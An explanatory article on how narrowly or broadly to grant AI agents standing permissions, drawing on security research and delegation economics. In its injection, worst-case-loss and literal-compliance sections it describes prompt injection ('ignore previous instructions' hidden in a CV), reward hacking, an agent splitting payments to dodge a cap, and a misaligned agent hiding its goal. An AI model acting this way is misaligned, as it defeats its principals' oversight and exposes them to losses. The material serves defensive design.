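# Purpose-Specific and Open-Ended Standing Permissions for AI Agents

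## What is a standing permission, and what makes one purpose-specific?

A standing permission stays in force over many actions, so its holder doesn't have to ask again before each one. For example, a standing order at a bank pays the rent every month, and a company card lets an employee buy train tickets without a new signature for each journey. Companies and individuals now also give standing permissions to AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools, over many steps, for someone else. A standing permission is purpose-specific if it names the purpose it serves and is not valid for any other. It is open-ended if it names no particular purpose, or one so wide that it rules out very little. Open-ended permissions usually have no end date either.

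Definitions of an AI agent differ more in wording than in substance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can decide and act autonomously, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which increases when a system has harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less supervision. This low need for supervision makes a standing permission attractive, because a person who has to confirm every step takes back much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

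### Being able and being entitled

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Computer-security texts often use the word for any party with its own login, including the agent, but the sense that matters for grants is the one used in the law of agency, where the principal is the party whose authority the agent exercises. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu state as a starting point that no automated system generates authority of its own.

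A principal gives an agent authority through a grant, which is the act or record that sets what the agent may do and on what conditions. Authority is everything the agent then has a right to do. A permission is a single operation or access that a computer system will allow, such as reading a folder or submitting a bank transfer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws much the same distinctions and treats approval as a separate concept. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive act or to a widening of the grant.

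AI agents often have permission to do things they have no authority to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. The organisation has given it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although nobody with the right to authorise the deletion has done so.

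The gap can also appear when software translates a grant into permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, but the system issues a credential with only a general permission to send mail. The mail server can check that credential correctly and still let the agent send the summary to Bob.

Even when permissions match authority, an agent can stay within both and still do something its principal would not have wanted. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent authorised to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below that amount passes the access check, but the check cannot show whether the refund called for a manager's opinion or fell in a period when the company had suspended refunds. They write this condition as R(α) = Valid and α ∉ I, meaning that the access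 rules accept the action α, but α lies outside I, the set of actions that the owner intends. Much of the argument over broad and narrow authority is about how much of I a principal should try to write into the grant and how much it should leave to the agent's judgement.

### The dimensions of a grant

A company could tell its accounts-payable agent to "pay approved invoices from listed suppliers, up to $5,000 each and $50,000 in all, until 31 March", or it could tell it to "manage our payments". The limits on a grant together make up its scope, which has at least seven dimensions.

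| Dimension | "Pay approved invoices…" | "Manage our payments" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settling approved invoices from listed suppliers | Whatever counts as managing payments |
| Actions | Paying | Paying, delaying, disputing, changing supplier records, perhaps borrowing |
| Resources | Unstated | Unstated; plausibly every account and payment system |
| Amounts | $5,000 per invoice, $50,000 in all | No stated limit |
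| Duration | Until 31 March | No end date |
| Onward delegation | Unstated | Unstated |
| Revocability | Unstated | Unstated |

The invoice grant leaves three of the seven rows blank, even though it looks careful. Unless the company fills them in, defaults apply, and these may just be the payment software's factory settings.

Unlike the other six, purpose can distinguish between two outwardly identical acts. A transfer of $4,000 to a listed supplier involves the same action, account and amount whether it settles an approved invoice or lends the supplier money for a month, but the invoice grant covers the invoice payment and not the loan. A grant is purpose-specific when it can permit one such act and exclude the other because of what each is for. The principal having a purpose in mind, or even mentioning one, is not enough. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy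 supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user's instruction named a purpose, but nothing limited the assistant's spending power to that purpose.

Software can check amounts and account numbers more easily than purposes, so a purpose is often expressed as a set of limits on the other dimensions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a published specification, links one mandate for what the agent buys to another for how it pays. According to a summary by Eco, a commercial vendor, a user whose agent will shop alone signs these limits in advance: the permitted merchants and items, and for payment, a budget, the permitted payees and payment instruments, an amount range, a date range and rules on recurrence. Eco says the specification also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

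*Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that "scope" may refer to an action (deleting a document), a resource (medical data) or both (editing a budget report). It adds that limits on resources are more tractable than limits on everything an agent might do. A grant can also have conditions, such as applying only within the European Union.

Limits on amounts can fail when an agent can pass its authority to another agent (onward delegation). The usual safeguard is attenuation, under which an agent can pass on no more authority than it holds. Attenuation alone is not enough. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. A total ceiling of $50,000 fails in the same way unless all the agents' spending is counted together.

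Revocability is how quickly and completely the principal can take the authority back. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), revocation should cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions, and delegation without revocation begins to resemble handing over the account. As Zhou and Zhang note, however, cancelling an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and information that has already reached its recipient cannot be recalled.

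Breadth is therefore a matter of degree on several scales at once, and no single number ranks all grants. If a grant is treated as the set of acts it allows, grant A is narrower than grant B when B allows everything A allows and something more (A ⊂ B). In many pairs, neither grant is narrower than the other. Authority to pay any supplier up to $500 and authority to pay one supplier up to $20,000 overlap, but neither contains the other, and which is riskier depends on the suppliers. Even "manage our payments" is limited, since it does not cover signing a lease.

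### How long a grant lasts and how much it covers

People who call a grant "open-ended" may mean that it has no end date or that it has no definite content, and they don't always say which. A grant can have either property without the other.

A grant can be brief and narrow, such as permission to pay one invoice today. It can be brief and broad, as when a company whose payment system has failed gives an agent full control of it for one night to restore it. "Manage our payments", with no end date, is both lasting and broad. The combination easiest to overlook is a lasting grant for one named purpose, such as paying the electricity bill every month, from a specified account to a specified company, until further notice. That is a standing permission in the full sense, though it would cover only the electricity bill even if it ran for ten years.

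The breadth and duration of a grant both affect exposure, the harm that can happen under the grant before someone notices and withdraws it. A broader grant can let a single act do more harm, and a longer one gives more occasions for a harmful act and is more likely to outlast the circumstances that justified it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes basing how long a permission lasts on the stakes of the task. It would allow "default standing permissions" for routine tasks with small and reversible effects. In fields such as healthcare, it would open access only when a task needs it and close it when the task ends, with a person's approval first where appropriate. This is a sensible default, but it leaves out recurring high-stakes tasks, such as paying suppliers.

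Kaul and colleagues propose a design for recurring work that separates the two questions. The owner signs a standing delegation that fixes the agent's identity, its maximum scope, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. This delegation alone cannot be used to move money or send a message. At the start of each cycle, the system uses it to create a short-lived task delegation, which stays within the standing one's limits and refers to the owner's current rules. A stolen task credential therefore works only briefly, and a change in the rules takes effect at the next cycle. The paper describes the design and a benchmark for testing it but reports no test results, so its performance in a working business is unknown.

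### When a supplier changes its bank details

Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives an email saying that a listed supplier has changed banks and wants a $4,200 invoice paid to its new account. The email may be genuine, or it may be a well-known kind of fraud.

Under the invoice grant, if the list records account numbers along with names, the new account is not on it, so the agent has no authority to pay there and must hold the invoice and ask. If the list has only names, the agent's authority depends on whether the account belongs to the supplier. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using evidence to settle a choice already within a grant and widening the grant, which only someone with the right to widen it can do. In their example, a trusted directory may tell the agent how to reach Alice, whom the user has authorised as a recipient, but a retrieved document containing an instruction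 to copy in Bob cannot add him. A supplier register checked by the company's staff could similarly confirm that the account belongs to the supplier. The email cannot, because its sender's identity is in doubt. If the agent pays a thief anyway, the caps limit the loss to $5,000 per invoice and $50,000 in all.

Under "manage our payments", keeping supplier records up to date is plausibly part of the job. The permission allows the agent to change the account number and pay at once, or to call the supplier on a known number first, so the outcome depends on the agent's judgement. An agent that falls for the email can send the payment for every later invoice to the same thief, limited only by the money available.

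But the supplier may really have changed banks. If so, an agent with the wide grant can verify the notice and pay the same afternoon. Under the invoice grant, if the list includes account numbers, the supplier has to wait until a member of staff reads the query. If the email came on 30 March, the grant may expire before that happens.

### The dispute

A principal cannot foresee how an agent will err or who will deceive it, but can limit the damage in advance by granting narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In their hypothetical example, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's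 privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments while the logs look legitimate. This could happen even if the agent were neither malicious nor incompetent. Any permission beyond what the task needs expands what a mistake or an intruder can affect, without helping the task. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs.

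Defenders of wide grants reply that nobody can write down everything a task needs, and that the point of delegating to an agent is to have unforeseen cases handled too. Booth and colleagues themselves ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may discover which resource it needs only after seeing intermediate results. Under a narrow grant, the agent is then either refused or has to request approval. Refusals leave work undone, and as requests accumulate, Shavit and colleagues warn, the user has to decide each one quickly and can give it less thought. The principal may therefore have more real control with a wide grant to a competent agent whose results someone reviews than with a narrow grant whose exceptions a tired person approves with little scrutiny.

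## What do formal limits on a grant protect against?

A formal limit is a restriction stated in the grant itself, such as a maximum amount, a list of payees or an end date. It most directly caps the harm that anyone can do with the agent's authority. Setting the limit also makes the principal think before granting anything. Once the limit exists, people can use it to judge whether an act was unauthorised, a bank can know what to refuse, someone has to renew the grant when it runs out, and people have a record to use in assigning blame and repairing damage. The cap works only if something outside the agent, usually software, blocks acts that exceed it, but several of the other benefits remain even when the limit exists only on paper.

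### Least privilege

The case for narrow authority in computing is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One was least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that each program should have only the privileges it needs, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They said it also means fewer privileged programs interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For example, if $4,200 goes missing from a company and only one of its twenty agents can move money, the company has one agent to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle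 to the military rule of "need-to-know".

These reasons apply even when the program is neither hostile nor badly made, because a program can run exactly as written and still do harm with authority it did not need.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic case, which he called a "nearly true story". It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

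1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler so that it also collected statistics on how customers used the language, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX.
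3. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer who had no right to change BILL learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and opened the file. The compiler wrote over the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it was a confused deputy because it had no way to indicate which authority applied to a given request. The code for writing debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when staff added the licence.

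That licence was also much broader than its purpose. The compiler needed to write one file, but staff gave it permission to write to a whole directory. Permission for STAT alone would have protected the billing records. The confusion would have remained, since a customer could still have named STAT, but Tymshare would have lost only some usage statistics.

Attempts to patch the rules went badly. Making the compiler refuse every file in SYSX could have blocked customers with legitimate access to some of them, and making it refuse only BILL would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He concluded that a file's name and the permission to use it should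 be combined in a single token, called a capability. A customer with no right to change BILL would then have had no token for that file to give the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the problem for AI agents. Let R be the set of pairs (party, resource) that the access rules allow. An agent is a confused deputy when (user, target) ∉ R, (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent uses its own access to do what the user asked. For example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which can open it, gives the employee the salaries.

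### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Tymshare's customer had an account and ran the compiler himself, but a stranger can misdirect an AI agent by putting instructions in text the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may do so.

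David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next, with nothing inside it to mark which part is instructions and which is material. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, but programmers could fix it by enforcing the separation that database engines make between commands and data. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop the attacks completely, though training and clever formatting make them fail more often.

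Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe such an attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service correctly identifies the caller but cannot detect that an outsider's email prompted the call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this type of attack as one in which the agent is authorised but the use is not intended.

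If nobody can reliably prevent the confusion, the damage depends on the agent's permissions. David C puts the impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) states that permissions broader or longer-lived than the task needs aggravate the risk. David C therefore recommends limits outside the model and cites the rule that while an agent processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the accounts-payable agent could not pay anyone while reading an email from a stranger, because the stranger has no right to make payments from the company's account.

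### The largest loss under each grant

The company from the earlier example can calculate how much it could lose under each of its two grants. Suppose it keeps $400,000 in the account the agent uses and has an unused overdraft of $100,000. Before 31 March it will owe $50,000 on genuine invoices, with a 2% charge for late payment. Software enforces the $5,000 cap on each payment, the $50,000 total and the end date. The supplier list holds only names, so a payment can still reach a thief's account.

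| Act | "Pay approved invoices…" | "Manage our payments" |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the wrong party | $50,000 (ten payments of $5,000) | $400,000 (the whole balance) |
| Drawing on the overdraft and paying the money away | Not possible | $100,000 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Not possible | Nothing further, since the diverted payments come out of the same balance |
| Leaving genuine invoices unpaid | $1,000 | $1,000 |
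| Largest total loss | $51,000 | $501,000 |

The invoice grant cuts the largest loss by $450,000, to about a tenth. The figures leave out legal costs and the anger of unpaid suppliers. Caps cannot prevent late charges, because an agent that pays nobody stays within every cap. If the supplier list recorded account numbers, the agent could still wrongly pay out $50,000, but only to known suppliers, and the company could ask them for it back.

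In symbols, let A(G) be all the sequences of acts that the enforced limits of grant G allow. The largest reachable loss is L(G) = max { loss(s) : s ∈ A(G) }. Nothing in this formula refers to why the agent acts or how likely any sequence is, so the same ceiling applies to very different causes:

- An honest error. The agent misplaces a decimal point and reads an invoice for $4,200 as one for $420,000. Under the wide grant, the balance and overdraft together cover the payment and it goes out. Under the invoice grant, the software refuses it.
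- Outside manipulation. The agent believes the fraudulent email about new bank details, and every payment it can make goes to the thief.
- A misaligned goal. The agent has come out of its training with an aim that differs from the company's, hides this, and deliberately picks the most damaging sequence open to it.

In all three cases the company loses at most $51,000 under the invoice grant and can lose several hundred thousand under the wide one.

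An expected loss, by contrast, multiplies each loss by its probability. A company that gave the worst case one chance in a thousand would count it as an expected loss of $501 under the wide grant and $51 under the narrow one, and might accept either for convenience. That estimate is only as good as the company's knowledge of the agent. Past good behaviour is evidence that ordinary errors are unlikely. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would respond to a future email from a thief, and little evidence of whether the agent behaves well only while the stakes are small. The less a principal can verify about an agent's motives, the more it has to rely on the ceiling, which it can calculate without knowing them.

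Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, observes that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however cleverly it reasons. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, point out that an agent without a permission cannot do the corresponding harm "even if it tries", and advise against letting an agent spend money if its task is to check a bank balance. Surapani and colleagues draw on research into reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure it was trained on but defeats its designers' intent. An agent's objective is therefore a poor guide to what its principal has authorised, and the boundary should sit outside the part of the system that training shapes.

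The ceiling works only as well as it is enforced. It fails if the agent can raise its own limit or use another agent's credential. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, note documented cases of language-model agents finding and exploiting system flaws to act beyond their authority. For such an agent, A(G) has to include whatever it can break into.

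### Limits that exist only on paper

If the company writes the $5,000 cap only into a policy document or the agent's instructions, the payment software will still send any amount, so the cap won't stop a thief or a misplaced decimal point. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call a permission that nothing checks at the moment of action "a recommendation, not a constraint". Surapani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to instructions. They argue that training makes a model less likely to propose unauthorised acts but doesn't rule them out, and that it leaves no evidence that anyone decided whether an act was allowed.

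Even so, writing the limit makes the company think about what access the agent needs. It has to check what its invoices usually come to before it can fill in "up to $5,000", and someone may ask why the agent can reach the overdraft at all. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone an occasion to judge whether the access is necessary. This benefit requires no software, but it disappears if staff copy the figures from a template.

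A written limit also provides a standard for judging an agent's actions afterwards. The $4,000 loan to a supplier is plainly unauthorised under the invoice grant, even if the software allowed it. Under "manage our payments", the company could argue for a long time about whether the loan was authorised. An auditor, an insurer or a court can apply the written standard as easily as the company can.

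Third parties can enforce a limit only if they know about it. A bank with the cap on file can stop a $6,000 payment that exceeds it, whether a clerk or a program does the checking, but the bank can't enforce a cap recorded only in the company's own files. In the attack on the invoice inbox, the payment service had a valid credential and no record that the original task was read-only, so it had no grounds to refuse.

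An end date of 31 March makes every later payment unauthorised and prompts a careful company to review the grant before then, but the agent's credential may keep working. Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the term "ghost execution" for payments that continue after their purpose has ended because nothing in the payment system records that it has. They argue that a grant should end when its justification does, whatever its end date, and they treat expiry as a practical backstop that shortens the time in which a stale grant can do harm. Surapani and colleagues warn against requiring renewal too often, because people who have to reauthorise constantly tire of it and click "remember my approval", which gives the agent a broad grant that nobody planned.

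A signed grant shows who gave the authority and for what. This matters more with AI agents than with employees, since nobody can discipline an agent and responsibility has to fall on the person or organisation behind it. A company can also use the record to identify payments that fell outside the grant and ask for them back. But software has to link the record of the grant to a record of what the agent did. Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe a system that signed authorisations and requests as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The fix was a single signature covering both documents.

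### Badly drawn limits

People can set limits too loosely or too tightly. In one experiment, Noyan took 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and labelled each with which of fifteen permissions it needed. Fixed sets of permissions for each department removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure that came from granting all fifteen. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's needs from its description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

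Some of that reduction came from taking away permissions the tasks needed. On 100 test tasks, at one typical setting, the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of cases and granted at least one surplus permission in 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a system fit for use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and no setting met that standard. A single author's test on an invented company cannot establish the rates for real companies, but it is good evidence that setting limits task by task is hard.

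Wrongly refusing an act usually does less harm than wrongly permitting one. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse everything except what someone has listed as allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden acts lets something through, perhaps unnoticed for years. A company that lists what its agent may do can correct the list after each wrongful refusal. In some cases, such as emergency access, a refusal can do more harm than a wrongful permission. A grant with several limits also survives a mistake in one of them. If a fraudulent supplier gets onto the approved list, the $50,000 cap still applies.

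Combinations of acts are harder to limit. A cap of $5,000 per payment still allows any number of payments. A cap on total spending solves this for money, but there is no equally simple solution for information. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where neither step is forbidden by itself. They count limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in the field.

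### False comfort

A limit can also look effective without reducing what an agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and identifies which of them three coding agents could bring about under thirteen configurations. OpenCode's "Plan" configuration bars its main agent from ordinary file editing, but the agent could still change files from the command line. It could reach 537 of the outcomes, all without the user's approval, and these were the same ones it could reach in the unrestricted "Build" configuration. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removed the command line as well, and the number of reachable outcomes fell to 76, from 552 in its other modes.

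The accounts-payable agent could have the same gap if it is barred from changing suppliers' bank details but can type any account number into the payment form.

This is a reason to count the outcomes an agent can bring about rather than its restrictions. The loss table does this for money. The count should also record who has to take part. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, a third coding agent, could reach 597 of the 599 outcomes in the mode that asks for approval and all of them with full access. However, 279 outcomes needed a second party's agreement in the approval mode, and none did under full access. The approval mode therefore protects the user to the extent that the user reads what the agent is asking for.

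### Literal compliance

An agent can satisfy every limit that the software checks and still defeat the purpose of the grant. If a supplier sends an invoice for $12,000, the agent might pay it in three instalments of $4,000, each within the software's $5,000 limit per payment. The company set that limit so that a person would review large invoices, and splitting the payment avoids the review. One objection to formal limits is that stating them more exactly makes an agent more likely to look for ways around them.

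Removing the cap would not reduce this risk, since the agent could then pay the $12,000 at once without anyone looking. A cap limits what the agent may do but doesn't give it a goal, so the agent also needs a statement of purpose. A purpose-specific grant includes one, so the company can call the split payment unauthorised even though the software allowed it. The overall total limits how often the agent can get around the cap by splitting payments. The company can also have the software apply the $5,000 cap to the total paid on each invoice, if the software can match payments to invoices.

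Holders sometimes evade a limit because it blocks work that has to be done. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example of a ban on passing a permission to anyone else. A holder who needs help will share a password or relay the helper's requests, and the log will then show the wrong person doing the work. Bucci and colleagues would let holders pass on a narrower permission that the principal can trace and cancel separately.

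## Why give an agent broad authority at all?

A principal gives an agent broad authority because the agent will know things when it acts that the principal didn't know when it wrote the grant. Suppose a supplier overcharged the company by $3,000 last month and now sends an approved invoice for $4,200. Under "manage our payments", the agent can pay $1,200 and settle both debts. Under the invoice grant, it can only pay the invoice in full or hold it, and if it pays and the supplier then goes bankrupt, the company may never recover its $3,000. The invoice grant rules out offsetting one debt against the other only because the company didn't think of it when writing the grant.

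*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes that successful delegation requires the agent to have enough discretion and to be sufficiently aligned with the principal. Economists have traditionally said less about discretion than about alignment.

### Contingencies nobody listed

A complete contingent contract specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. A principal who had one would not need to rely on the agent's judgement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people can rarely write one. They fail to imagine every circumstance, and drafting terms for those they do imagine takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some important facts, such as whether a supplier is stalling in bad faith. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract that looks complete usually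 has gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same difficulties when designers choose a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A written grant is open to the same errors because it also tries to settle in advance what an agent should do. The problem is worse for AI agents because, as *Overlaying Governance* notes, they discover new tools and other agents while they work.

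Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later has a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on moving boxes, it will ignore the vase and may knock it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom fill the gaps in her contract. Adding a general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't solve the problem. That rule is wrong if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and there is no time to go around. It may be right again if the patients believe that breaking this vase would anger their gods.

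The robot in the example learned from a single narrow reward. An agent built on a language model has learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave, so it would probably avoid the vase without being told to. This strengthens the case for giving agents discretion, since a grant that specifies everything leaves them no room to use their judgment.

But an agent that can find methods nobody foresaw can also find bad ones. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without ever finishing the race, a strategy its designers hadn't anticipated.

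Someone still has to decide what to do in situations the instructions don't cover. According to the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the right to decide should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. If that party is the agent, the best arrangement may be to sell it the firm, so that it gains or loses by everything it does. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to give it the human's true utility function, a full account of what the human values and how much. Nobody knows how to do this. The theory therefore supports leaving an AI agent some of the unforeseen decisions, but not all of them.

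### Formal and real authority

A company might let the agent propose and have a manager decide, so that it can use the agent's knowledge without giving up control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the manager may then control less than she seems to. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. If the manager knows nothing about the options and the agent wants roughly what she wants, she does best to approve whatever it proposes, because any choice she made herself would probably be worse.

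In their model, the manager learns enough to judge the options with probability p, and the agent does so with probability q. The manager's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she expects:

- pB + (1 − p)qαB if she keeps the right to decide
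- qαB + (1 − q)pB if the agent has it.

Suppose B is $100,000, p is 0.2, q is 0.8 and α is 0.7. She expects $64,800 if she keeps the right and $60,000 if she gives it away. Even if she keeps it, the agent's proposal goes through without her being able to judge it in 64% of cases, and she makes an informed choice in only 20%.

This comparison assumes that the agent works equally hard either way. Aghion and Tirole argue for delegation because an agent has more reason to investigate, and so works harder, if nobody can overrule it. In the example, giving the agent the right to decide is worthwhile once it finds a project in about 90% of cases instead of 80%.

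That argument applies only weakly to AI agents. Employees may stop looking for ideas if their boss keeps rejecting them, but a company can usually have an AI agent investigate every case regardless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do suggest using the model to study human control of future AI systems that might strategically resist correction, but they call the implications speculative.

The argument about information applies fully to AI agents. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. A company therefore gains little control by withholding formal authority from a well-informed agent unless someone takes the time to learn what the agent knows. Aghion and Tirole warn that an overloaded manager ends up approving many poor projects.

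Their model also suggests that a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to it or on which it can trust the agent, and keep those it already understands well. Companies often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep advertising and union negotiations at headquarters, because these affect the whole firm.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle option, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the activity later, though stopping it causes some loss. The principal then intervenes only when letting the activity continue would do more harm than stopping it. This would work for the accounts-payable agent only when someone can still reverse the payment.

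### How much freedom should an agent have?

Economists have a standard model of how much freedom to give an agent that is better informed than its principal but wants something slightly different. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the model to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended it in 1991, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended it again. The principal in this model cannot tie the agent's pay to the agent's decisions. It can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite. This is close to what a company does when it writes a grant of permissions for an AI agent.

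Suppose an AI agent orders spare parts for a factory each month. The right amount to spend, θ, depends on the condition of the machines, which only the agent can observe. In units of $100,000, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent prefers to spend θ + b, perhaps because its training penalised shortages more than waste. The company's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and θ, so doubling an error quadruples the loss.

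If the company gives the agent no discretion, it has to set one amount for every month. The best choice is the midpoint, 1/2, and the expected loss is the variance of θ:

∫₀¹ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

With full discretion, the agent spends θ + b every month. The error is always b, so the loss is b².

The third option is to let the agent spend anything up to a cap, c. It then spends θ + b when θ is below c − b, and c otherwise. The expected loss is:

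L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

To find the best cap, differentiate with respect to c, which gives b² − (1 − c)². This is zero when c = 1 − b. Putting that cap back into the formula gives:

L(1 − b) = b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

The result holds for a bias b of up to 1/2. With a larger bias, the agent would want to exceed any useful cap every month, so the company does just as well by fixing spending at 1/2.

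| Agent's bias (b) | Loss with no discretion | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

The square root of each loss gives a typical error in dollars. Under a fixed budget, this error is about $28,900 for any agent, because it comes from what the company doesn't know about its own machines. Under full discretion, the error is the agent's bias, so full discretion beats a fixed budget only when b is below 1/√12, or about 0.29. The company should therefore prefer full discretion if the agent would overspend by $10,000, but not if it would overspend by $40,000.

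With a cap of $60,000, even the second agent does slightly better than a fixed budget, with a typical error of $27,300. For any bias up to 1/2, the best cap also does better on average than full discretion, and it never does worse in any month. If the factory needs the full $100,000, the cap makes the agent underspend by b, the same amount it would have overspent with full discretion. In other months when the cap applies, the error is at most b and usually smaller.

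Freedom within a firm cap can therefore beat both extremes. The cap matters much less when the agent's preferences are close to the company's. At b = 0.1, moving from a fixed budget to full discretion removes 88% of the expected loss, and adding the cap removes only about 2% more of the original loss. In that case, a cap mainly protects against an agent that turns out to be very different from what the company expected.

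The best cap rises as the bias shrinks. This matches Holmström's finding, summarised in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), that an agent should get more discretion as its preferences come closer to the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek show that permitting a continuous range of decisions is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned. But Ball and Gao report Melumad and Shibano's finding that allowing just two decisions can be better if the bias changes sharply with circumstances.

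### How well the model fits AI agents

The model assumes the agent observes θ perfectly, but an AI agent can misread the condition of the machines. If its estimates have random errors with variance σ² and it adds its bias to them, the expected loss from full discretion is b² + σ². Even an agent with no bias would then do worse than a fixed budget if its typical error exceeded $28,900. The case for discretion therefore depends on the agent knowing more than the principal and having roughly the right goals.

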